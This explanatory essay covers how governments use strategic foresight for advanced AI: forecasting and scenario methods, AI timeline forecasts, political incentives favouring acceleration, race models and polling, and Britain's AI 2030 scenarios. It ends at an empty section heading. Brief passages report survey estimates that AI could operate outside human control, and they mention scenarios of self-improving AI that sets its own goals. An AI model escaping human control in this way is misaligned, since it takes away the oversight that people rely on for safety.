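# Government foresight for advanced AI: how it is built and why it is hard to sustain

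## What government foresight is and how it is applied to AI

Strategic foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to improve decisions made now. Governments have applied it to ageing populations, defence and net zero emissions, and in the past few years to artificial intelligence (AI), particularly systems far more capable than today's. *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (School of International Futures, 2021) contrasts foresight with ordinary strategic planning. Planners usually extrapolate from the present, while foresight practitioners start from a range of futures and work back to what each would mean for a current decision.

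Foresight is done either by a foresight unit, a permanent team inside a government or parliament, or by a department that uses the methods for a single project. *Government Foresight Programs Around the World*, by the futurist Ross Dawson, counted 79 foresight bodies in 52 countries in September 2026. Dawson compiled the list himself, so it is only a rough indication of scale.

### The methods, applied to one question

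Finance and labour ministries already have reason to ask whether AI will replace most office work by 2030. Each of the main foresight methods would produce a different kind of document on that question.

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of change that could matter later. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from Britain's Government Office for Science, recommends that a team collect short notes on trends and "weak signals", sort them in a workshop by likelihood and impact, and write up perhaps four to eight, including some that are unlikely but would have a large impact. On office work, the notes might cover a fall in junior recruitment at law firms, a bank that has stopped replacing clerks who leave, and the growing length of the software tasks that AI systems complete on their own. The resulting watch list does not answer the ministry's question, but it may show earlier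 than official statistics that the question has become urgent.

A forecast states how likely a defined event is by a defined date. "Replace most office work" is too loose to forecast, but a forecaster could give a 10% probability to something like "By 31 December 2030, Britain will have fewer than half as many office jobs as in 2025." Once the date has passed, anyone can score the forecast, commonly with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. The 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. One score proves little, but a long record shows whose probabilities deserve attention. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own published scenario of AI progress in a similar way. The quantitative measures had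 moved at roughly 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

The wording of a forecast matters because AI being able to do most office work is a different event from AI having replaced most office workers. The best-known forecasts concern the first. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes seriously the possibility that AI will speed up its own development, but in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) he argues that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

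A scenario is a coherent account of one plausible future, used to test plans rather than to predict. Writers build a set of scenarios from critical uncertainties, the factors that are both highly important and highly uncertain. In the simplest version, they cross two of these factors to make a grid of four scenarios. For office work, one axis could run from stalled to continued AI progress, and the other from employers using AI to assist staff to employers using it to replace them. The British Government Office for Science took a more elaborate approach in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), combining six critical uncertainties into five scenarios. Two of the five assume the same technology, AI that matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In "Augmented Growth", people stay involved in most tasks and many new roles appear. In "Transformation Economy", employers push people out of most tasks and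 the profits go largely overseas. Because AI is equally capable in both, even a perfect forecast of its capability would not be enough to predict what happens to jobs.

A stress test checks whether a policy still meets its aim in each of several scenarios. For example, a scheme might retrain redundant office staff for other office jobs. In the Augmented Growth scenario, the trainees can find such jobs. In Transformation Economy, AI systems fill those vacancies first, so officials might decide to add income support or set a level of unemployment at which the money moves elsewhere. The test produces a list of changes to the policy. The Government Office for Science estimates that a group of four to sixteen people can run one in a day with ready-made scenarios. A team that writes its own scenarios should expect to take several weeks.

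In a tabletop exercise, people respond to a single scenario. RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, although definitions vary. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that each "Day After AGI" exercise opens with an acute crisis for American security that also marks a stage on the way to a world transformed by AI. A simulated National Security Advisor then leads the players in working out what the crisis implies. RAND's Rich Girven reports 52 two-hour sessions over about a year, each on one of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player-hours in total, or about 13 players a session. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

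A role-playing exercise on office work might begin with several insurers closing their claims departments on the same morning. Players acting for the treasury, the labour ministry, a union and an AI company would find out who has the power to act and what information they lack. They would not learn how likely such closures are.

Several of these methods took shape at RAND in the two decades after the Second World War. Herman Kahn wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might start and unfold, so that officials would think through plans they had left vague. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers several rounds of questionnaires. Pierre Wack and Ted Newland later brought scenarios into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Their scenarios in the early 1970s included a sharp rise in the oil price, so Shell's managers had already considered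 one when it came in late 1973. Advocates of scenarios still cite the episode, though one company's experience is weak evidence that the method works.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

The choice between a forecast and a set of scenarios depends partly on whether the problem involves risk or deep uncertainty. Risk means that someone can estimate the probabilities, usually because similar events have happened many times. For example, a flood agency with decades of river records can multiply the yearly chance of a flood by the likely damage and compare the result with the price of a barrier. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the probabilities and may not be able to list all the outcomes.

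The Government Office for Science treats the future of AI as a case of deep uncertainty, which it believes neither more data nor more calculation can resolve, and it assigns no likelihoods to its scenarios. That position seems a little too strong, because data do settle some narrower questions, such as how long a task current systems can handle. But no country has ever had an economy in which machines could do most cognitive work, so there is no equivalent of the river records.

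Without likelihoods, an official with five plausible futures and one budget has no guide to how much to spend on each, and may well plan for the most comfortable one. Officials can use unreliable probabilities without trusting them too far by working out a break-even point. If a preparation costs *C* and would save *L* should the event occur, it pays on average whenever the probability *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. For example, if £1 billion spent now on systems for paying emergency income support would save £10 billion in a wave of office redundancies, the threshold is 10%, and the minister needs to judge only whether *p* is plausibly above that. *L* is often a guess as well, so foresight teams also look for robust measures, which do tolerably well in every scenario even if they are the best choice in none.

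### What a government has to assemble

A single foresight workshop needs little more than a room and a facilitator, but continuous work needs more. *Supporting decision making with strategic foresight* (Monteiro and Dal Borgo, 2023), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), names five elements: demand and a mandate, skills, institutional arrangements, a place in the policy cycle, and feedback from users. The paper offers this framework as hypotheses for others to test.

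A mandate allows a foresight unit to raise questions that no one has asked it. Spain created its National Office of Foresight and Strategy by royal decree in January 2020. The office works within the cabinet and reports to the prime minister and the prime minister's chief of staff. It can propose its own briefings, and it sends the prime minister one every week. Monteiro and Dal Borgo contrast this with the US Environmental Protection Agency in the 1980s, whose offices tried various foresight tools. Demand for the results was weak, and many of the projects ran only once.

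Foresight also requires trained staff. Monteiro and Dal Borgo describe interviews in which representatives of 19 American federal agencies recommended building skills in-house to avoid depending too heavily on contractors. Britain trains civil servants more widely. According to the Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, they can take a one-hour introduction online or a three-week course at about two hours a week. AI foresight needs people who can run a scenario workshop and judge whether a laboratory's claim about its newest model is credible, and training of that length can teach only the first of these skills.

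Those people also need evidence that the public does not have. Some of it is technical, such as test results on unreleased models, and some is secret, such as intelligence about AI programmes abroad. For its 2026 scenarios, the Government Office for Science worked with the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. A unit that relies on secret evidence, however, can publish less and gets less criticism from outside experts.

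A foresight project also needs a client, ideally a named person with a decision to make. The Government Office for Science advises foresight teams to involve decision-makers early and throughout, because the benefits come from taking part rather than from receiving a final report. The School of International Futures, which studied eight governments, likewise found that a visible champion was sometimes critical. A project can lose that support if its champion loses an election or changes jobs.

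The last requirement is therefore a link to budgets or another fixed point in the policy cycle, so that officials have to consult the work whoever is in charge. Governments most often fall short on this requirement. Monteiro and Dal Borgo call the distance between foresight and action the "impact gap". Priebe, Veit and Warnke concluded from their research on Germany, which the OECD summarises in *A framework for rethinking institutional set-ups for anticipatory innovation*, that creating and funding units does not necessarily lead to forward-looking policy. In *Towards anticipatory governance guidelines for public sector organisations*, Tõnurist and Orlik write that few governments use such methods systematically, and that those that do connect them poorly with policy development.

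### Why advanced AI strains these methods

Most subjects of government foresight change slowly. A population projection from three years ago is still usable, for example, but AI capabilities can change radically within one planning cycle. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, an independent evaluator, of the longest software tasks that leading models complete on their own about half the time. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. The measure applies to software tasks at a modest level of reliability, and the office warns against reading it as a measure of autonomy in other kinds of work. Even so, a department that fixed its assumptions in early 2024 was planning around a very different technology two years later. The office's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, prepared for a summit in November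 2023, warned that parts of it might soon be out of date.

Forecasts also become outdated. The AI Futures Project, an American research group, revises its own several times a year. In April 2026 one of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that their dates had hardly moved. Less than three months later the group moved them much earlier.

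The reason for that November revision also shows how much of the evidence is held inside companies. METR had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. RAND and government analysts cannot observe such an acceleration from outside the company.

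They depend on what a company agrees to show them or its evaluators. The METR estimate influenced the new forecasts the most, and some of the other inputs were Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research it had automated.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By then, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They made these forecasts by converting METR's estimate into a 1.7-fold speed-up attributable to AI and extending recent trends in several ways. A straight-line extrapolation put the superhuman researcher before the end of 2027, while another, based on workers' own reports of how much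 AI helps them, gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7-fold figure, gave a median of February 2027. In August, even the most aggressive version of that model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. The group calls its analysis of what the model got wrong highly preliminary. Several of the methods also use data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

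Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives his median date for full automation as 2040, without defining the term. Erdil and Kokotajlo, his opponent in the discussion, disagree mainly about the chance of a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems would keep improving AI research on a fixed stock of computing power, each generation using the same chips more efficiently, until ten years of progress fit into about six months. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10–20% chance of this over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%, because he thinks companies are close to automating the whole research process. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the discussion, holds a view somewhere between theirs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he expects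 superintelligence by 2030 but rejects the idea that a system like OpenAI's GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work, since current models lack basic learning abilities.

Erdil puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at over 50%. Comparing these estimates is fairer than comparing the dates 2027 and 2040, which refer to different events and so exaggerate the disagreement. For a preparation that breaks even at a 10% chance, like the income-support example, a government could use either estimate and reach the same decision. The disagreement matters for more expensive measures that break even at 30% or 40%. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needs a plan on either estimate.

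Some of these dates are sooner than the period official guidance tells foresight teams to study. The Government Office for Science defines horizon scanning as a search for threats and opportunities beyond the parliamentary term, and in its toolkit it tells project teams to look past the next election, to 10 or 20 years or more. A British parliament can sit for five years. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI research will be automated, and quite possibly that AI will be able to do all office work, within the American presidential term that runs from January 2025 to January 2029. "Long-horizon AI policy work" is therefore best understood as analysis of and preparation for AI capabilities or effects that have not yet arrived, however close they may be. Ministers usually have weak electoral reasons to pay for benefits that will arrive under a successor, but if the shorter forecasts are right,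 a minister who puts off the work could still be in office when the country needs it.

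## Why governments favour acceleration now over preparation for later

Ministers who expect advanced AI to arrive while they are still in office have other reasons to put off preparing for it. Many of these are also reasons for national acceleration, a policy of prioritising faster domestic AI development and adoption, usually to gain growth or a lead over rivals. Two recent decisions fit this pattern. In 2026 the White House withdrew an AI order, and the European Union postponed some duties in its AI Act.

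### The incentives

Preparation costs money immediately, while most of its benefits come later. A system for paying emergency income support would compete with hospitals and tax cuts in this year's budget, even if nobody needed it until 2031.

Successful preparation also leaves little to see. Governments and companies spent heavily before January 2000 to fix computers that stored years as two digits. Few important systems failed, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was never that great. A minister who prevented an AI-enabled cyberattack would face the same argument, and might not be able to describe the attack without revealing secrets.

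A benefit that voters can see may still arrive under another government. For example, a minister could spend three years building a laboratory to test AI systems, then lose an election before the laboratory finds its first dangerous flaw, leaving a successor to announce it.

Acceleration gives leaders something to announce straight away. In January 2025, on President Trump's second day back in office, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle launched the Stargate data-centre venture at the White House. They promised to invest $500 billion over four years and create more than 100,000 jobs. Most of the construction was still to come, but the president could already present the venture as an achievement.

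The companies that gain from speed are also well organised. An AI developer can estimate what a six-month delay would cost it and hire lobbyists accordingly. The people a delay might protect are spread across the population, and few of them have enough at stake individually to campaign for it. The economist Mancur Olson described this imbalance between small and large groups in the 1960s. In AI, governments' lack of expertise adds to the companies' advantage. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners, most of them current or former officials. Many respondents worried that a government without its own technical staff has to rely on companies' claims about their products, and some thought that companies could use this to shape policy in their own interest.

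However, not all the companies want more speed. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even leaders of companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. President Trump has resisted because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Lobbying therefore cannot fully explain American policy.

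### A worked example

Suppose a measure costs 10 now and has a 20% chance of averting a loss of 200 in year six. The expected saving is 40. Economists discount future benefits, partly because the same money could earn a return elsewhere. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the saving is worth 40/1.03⁶ today, or about 33.5. Subtracting the cost leaves society with an expected gain of about 23.5.

The leader who must approve the measure has a 50% chance of still being in office in year six and, if so, a 10% chance of getting the credit. A leader who cared only about credit would value the benefit at 40 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2, even before discounting.

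| | Society | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving | 40 | 40 |
| Share counted | 100% | 5% |
| Benefit before discounting | 40 | 2 |
| Benefit today, at 3% a year | 33.5 | 1.7 |
| Cost | 10 | 10 |
| Net result | +23.5 | −8.3 |

The leader's reluctance comes much more from the low chance of getting credit than from impatience. Discounting removes only 6.5 of the 40, and even at 7% a year the saving would be worth about 26.7. But a leader who was certain to be in office in year six would still value the saving at only about 3.4, so longer terms or an earlier arrival of advanced AI would not be enough to change the decision. With a 50% chance of being in office, the leader would need about a 60% chance of credit to break even.

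Real leaders also care about their country and their reputation in history. In this example, a leader would approve the measure if they gave society's net gain a little over a third of the weight they gave the political loss. Fear of blame could have the same effect as hope of credit if voters punished leaders for failing to prevent harm. The best evidence on whether voters do this comes from floods and hurricanes.

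### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US federal disaster spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, using data for almost all of the country's 3,141 counties. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning. For each county, they added up the spending and the disaster damage in the three years before an election, then estimated how each was related to the vote for the president's party. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings between elections, so they were mainly comparing each county with itself over time.

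Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party, and the government spent roughly $27,000 on relief for each additional vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. The damage itself also had no statistically significant effect, so fear of being blamed for it would have given presidents little reason to prepare.

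Healy and Malhotra then estimated the value of the preparedness spending that voters were failing to reward. A 1% increase in this spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Because damage averaged $47 billion per cycle and preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, the increase cost $6.7 million and prevented $49.4 million of damage, a return of about $7.37 per dollar. They put the total return at about $15 per dollar when they included later cycles, assuming 4% annual interest and defences that lose 6% of their value each year. The invented measure above returns about $3.40 per dollar.

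These are average returns, and Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that a government that has already built the most useful flood defences would get less from the next one. Still, between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million a year on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra calculated that spending an extra dollar per person on preparedness in the 2000 cycle, or $291 million in all, would have produced a net gain of about $4.07 billion if it had worked as well as earlier spending.

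Their results fit some of the incentives described above better than others. Voters did not reward projects that began and ended within one presidential term, as they should have if the main problem were that successors take the credit. Spending in the year before an election had a similar effect on votes to spending over three years, though it should have won more votes if voters had very short memories. Voters did not reward larger projects either. The only explanation that received some support was that people value money paid to them personally, since relief won votes only when it went to individuals. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, which was too little to test whether personal payments would make preparedness popular as well.

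*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the conclusion that voters care only about relief. In large national surveys, most Americans wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less money for other programmes. Respondents preferred prevention to relief and were more likely to reward candidates for it. Many raised prevention before the questions mentioned it. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as others, which makes it less likely that respondents were just giving the answer that sounded responsible.

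Both sets of findings can be true, because a survey tells people that a candidate spent money on prevention, whereas in an ordinary election they may never find out. Gilens and colleagues suggest that this lack of information may explain why voters don't reward prevention spending. They cite research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. A politician who believes this has little reason to publicise prevention, so voters hear even less about it.

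Publicity may help governments win votes for disaster preparation, as an American programme called Project Impact illustrates. In the late 1990s it gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders in preparing for disasters. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the change in vote share for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the communities may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was later credited with limiting the damage.

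Disasters can also create support for preparation, though it may not last. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Californians voted to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control, although experts had been warning about the state's levees before the storm. In New Orleans, 30% of residents in late 2006 named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, but the wording probably doesn't explain such a large drop. An AI disaster might give governments a similarly short time to get preparation funded.

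### When governments do invest for the long term

The political scientist Alan Jacobs studied governments that did accept costs now for benefits much later. *Governing for the Long Term* (2011) compares pension decisions in Britain, Germany, the United States and Canada over roughly a century. Jacobs argues that governments make such investments only when leaders feel safe enough electorally to impose the cost, believe the investment will pay off, and have institutions that let them overcome opposition from the organised groups that would lose from it.

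Canada's pension reform of the late 1990s met these conditions well. The plan's chief actuary had projected that its fund would run out by 2015. The federal and provincial governments agreed to raise contributions from 5.6% of covered earnings in 1996 to 9.9% in 2003 and to invest the surplus. The governing party faced a divided opposition, and no single government had to take all the blame for the increase because several had agreed to it.

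AI preparation does badly on the second condition. Nobody can date the arrival of advanced AI as confidently as an actuary can estimate how many people will reach retirement age in 20 years. Whether AI preparation meets the third condition depends on the measure. AI companies have little reason to oppose a better unemployment system but may fight hard against compulsory tests that delay a product.

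Jacobs and Scott Matthews also ran survey experiments on why citizens discount future benefits. Americans supported a policy less when its benefits were further in the future. Much of the reason was doubt that the benefits would ever arrive, including doubt that politicians would keep their promises. Impatience mattered less. A government could therefore gain support for long-term AI policy by making its commitments harder to reverse, for instance with a protected fund or a legal duty to report.

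### Rivalry between states

President Trump's argument about China would apply even to a leader with no elections to win. Race dynamics are the pressure on each competitor to move faster, or take less care, because others may do so. Two games from game theory describe different versions of that pressure. In both, countries A and B each choose whether to restrain AI development for safety or accelerate it. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better.

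In a prisoner's dilemma, each country's best result is to accelerate while the other holds back:

| | B restrains | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A accelerates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If country B shows restraint, country A gets 4 by accelerating and 3 by showing restraint. If B accelerates, A gets 2 by accelerating and 1 by showing restraint. A should therefore accelerate whatever it expects B to do, and so should B. They end up with 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had shown restraint. Trust does not help in a single round of this game, because a country certain of its rival's restraint would still do better by accelerating. To make restraint worthwhile, the countries would have to change the payoffs, for example with penalties for breaking an agreement, or expect to meet again often enough for retaliation to matter.

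A stag hunt has almost the same payoffs, except that joint restraint is the best result for both. The name comes from a story in which hunters must work together to catch a stag, but each can catch a hare alone.

| | B restrains | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A accelerates | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A should do whatever it expects B to do. If A puts the probability that B will restrain at *p*, restraint gives it an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and acceleration gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is better when *p* is above 50%. Two countries that both want a slower pace could still race if each doubted that the other would restrain. If being left behind were more dangerous, with a payoff of −3 instead of 1, A would need to be more than 83% confident that B would restrain. Inspections and other ways of checking an agreement help in this game because they can raise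 *p*.

Which table fits better depends largely on what leaders believe about AI. A leader who thinks the first country to build very advanced AI will dominate the others, at little risk to itself, faces a prisoner's dilemma. A leader who thinks hurried AI could escape everyone's control faces something closer to a stag hunt, because they see no benefit in winning the race. American opinion on AI weapons has some features of a stag hunt. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons* (2025) reports a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in which 39% supported developing them and 48% were opposed. Support rose to 53% if another country was developing them. So at least some Americans want restraint only if rivals also show it, although a question about weapons is a poor guide to views on civilian AI.

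### A model of the race itself

Both tables treat acceleration as a yes-or-no choice. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, instead models it as a matter of degree. In its model, several teams race to build the first very advanced AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety precautions, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

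A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. This ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a margin *d* and takes precautions *s*. The follower can win by reducing its own precautions to just below *s* − *d*, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − *d*. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Reducing precautions is better for the follower whenever *es* is greater than *d*, so the leader can take precautions only up to *d*/*e* without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses *s* = 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5,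 the chance of disaster falls to 60%. If the lead also grows to 0.5, the leader can take full precautions.

More competing teams generally make the race more dangerous. For example, if capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, enmity is 1, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *s* = 1/*n*. The chance of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

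Information about capabilities can also increase the danger. In the same setting, when two teams learn each other's capabilities, the gap between them averages one-third, which gives an average chance of disaster of about 67%, compared with 50% when they know nothing. Teams that discover they are nearly level have the strongest reason to cut corners. Intelligence on how advanced a rival's AI is could therefore make a race between governments worse, whereas proof that the rival is keeping to an agreement would help in a stag hunt.

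The model simplifies by assuming that teams cannot negotiate, that every precaution slows a team down, and that there is only one race. In practice, some safety work also makes products more useful, and a government can regulate several companies at once. The formulas show which changes would make a race safer or more dangerous, but their percentages are not estimates of real risk.

### The case for acceleration

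The same model provides one of the best arguments for moving fast. A leader can take more precautions when its lead is larger, so a country a year ahead of its rival could spend six months testing a system and still finish first. On this view, slowing down now uses up the lead that a careful country will need later, when the systems are more dangerous.

It is unclear how much the United States could slow down without losing its lead. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which puts the performance gap between American and Chinese models at roughly 3 points, down from 17 in 2023. Supporters of acceleration can treat the shrinking gap as a reason to hurry, but it also weakens their argument, because the gap shrank during years of rapid American development. Chinese developers can speed up in response, and an American government with a comfortable lead would still face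 all the incentives against using it to proceed more cautiously.

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, considers the urgency of recent American policy appropriate because China plans to use AI to disrupt American military superiority.

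A government also learns what AI can and cannot do by adopting it. Officials who use it every day can learn where it fails, which records it cannot read and which suppliers exaggerate, and scenario writers need that knowledge too. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, one respondent expected the military with the highest "learning rate" to outperform others even if its AI was slightly worse. Another thought the armed forces would have to experiment and accept some failures. But learning by use works best when failures are small and reversible, and agencies have to record them. Other respondents complained that the government had no independent way to test AI systems. If so, it may adopt many of them and learn mainly what its suppliers tell it.

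Delay can also leave defenders worse off. Speed of response was named among the largest gaps in defending against AI threats by 59% of respondents, more than any other gap. Of the 42 who answered the section on cybersecurity, 57% expected AI to favour attackers in the near term, but 88% expected it to bring significant or transformational gains for defence. If a country withheld the best tools from its own hospitals and power companies, criminals would still get similar tools before long.

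Finally, delaying AI also delays its benefits. More than half of those who described what AI could offer humanity mentioned health, and about 30 expected much faster scientific discovery. If AI leads to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, each year of delay means 100,000 more deaths. These deaths are as hard to see as the ones a successful precaution prevents, so a government can be too cautious for the same reason it can be too hasty.

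Suppose that the measure in the worked example, besides costing 10 now, also slowed AI adoption and so cost society another 10 at the end of each of the six years. At a 3% discount rate, those losses are worth about 54 today, far more than the expected saving of 33.5, so a government should reject the measure. But many preparations do not slow AI development or adoption. A government can design an income-support system, train officials or write scenarios while its companies develop AI as fast as they can. The arguments for acceleration apply to costly delay, so they give no reason to neglect preparations of this kind.

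### What the public and officials think

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too quick. The pollsters interviewed 2,140 people on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China.

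Other polls had broadly similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of adults surveyed in February thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% too slowly. Around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans also thought it was advancing too quickly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that in a September poll, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

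Such opinions pressure politicians only if they affect votes. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party. With no party clearly ahead, a worried voter has no obvious way to reward preparation. People who want AI to develop more slowly may also oppose higher taxes to fund a testing laboratory. The polls are therefore good evidence that the public is not indifferent, but weak evidence that preparing for advanced AI would win a leader votes. They resemble the disaster research in this respect.

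Many security officials seem worried too. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked them for the probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. 87% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains by 2032.

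These figures describe a group of experienced people and cannot represent American officials in general. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, conducted the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on the most advanced AI. The researchers invited 350 people through professional networks and participants' recommendations, and 111 completed the questionnaire between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience. The researchers acknowledge that people who already worried about AI may have been more willing to spend 30 to 50 minutes answering questions about it.

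About 34 of the 111 respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. In the report's foreword, they are described as a majority, but they are a majority (61%) only of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions. Many of the others were too uncertain to name an acceptable level.

Their worry did not lead them to agree on slowing down, either. When asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38% of respondents wanted a balance, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed, so the groups favouring safety and speed differed by only a few people. Respondents agreed more that governments are unprepared. They commonly saw no framework for turning a warning sign into a decision, and one thought that colleagues were still "fighting the war of 2023". *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published by the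 Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, similarly reports that almost all of the foreign policy experts it covered thought governments were not keeping up with AI.

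## The British government's AI scenarios for 2030

Writing scenarios is one of the cheaper ways a government can prepare, and it doesn't delay anyone's products. In 2023, Britain's Government Office for Science, which works under the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030. It replaced them in 2026 using much the same method, so comparing the two sets shows how official expectations changed.

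### How the office built the first set

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) began with 27 uncertainties about AI, drawn from published research and expert workshops. The office grouped them into five critical uncertainties: AI's capability, who owns and can use it, its safety, how widely people use it, and the geopolitical context. It then set two extreme outcomes for each. For capability, one extreme was AI that in 2030 still answered one request at a time under human oversight, and the other was an early AGI that could improve itself and set its own goals. The office admitted that such either-or choices were unrealistic, but they limited the combinations to 2⁵, or 32.

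Next, the team compared every outcome with every outcome on the other four axes, which made 40 pairs, and looked for pairs that could not plausibly occur together. This technique, called General Morphological Analysis, can shorten a list quickly because ruling out one pair eliminates eight of the 32 combinations. For example, experts thought that close global cooperation fitted best with safer AI. If they had decided that close cooperation and unsafe AI could never coexist, they would have eliminated every combination containing both. The analysis left 13 combinations. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting, and the team wrote a narrative for each.

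The final five scenarios included some unlikely ones because the experts were not voting on likelihood. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source developers overtake the big laboratories in the late 2020s. Yet *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), a paper by the same office, reports that most of the experts consulted doubted that open-source models would catch up. Keeping the scenario was reasonable in a set meant to stretch officials' thinking, as long as nobody mistook the set for the five most likely futures.

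More than 70 people from universities, companies and government departments contributed through workshops and peer review. The 2023 paper credited over 30 outside experts, so the larger figure probably includes officials and later reviewers. Contributors included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. They know the technology unusually well, but the UK government warned that many of those who predicted AGI was near had a commercial interest in it.

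The Government Office for Science also commissioned workshops with 32 members of the public. Participants preferred "AI Disappoints", the scenario with the least progress. They considered job losses inevitable and wanted the government to help people retrain, though they expected older workers to struggle. The office acknowledged that the exercise was small and rushed, and that its scenarios emphasised risks.

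### Eighteen months to publication

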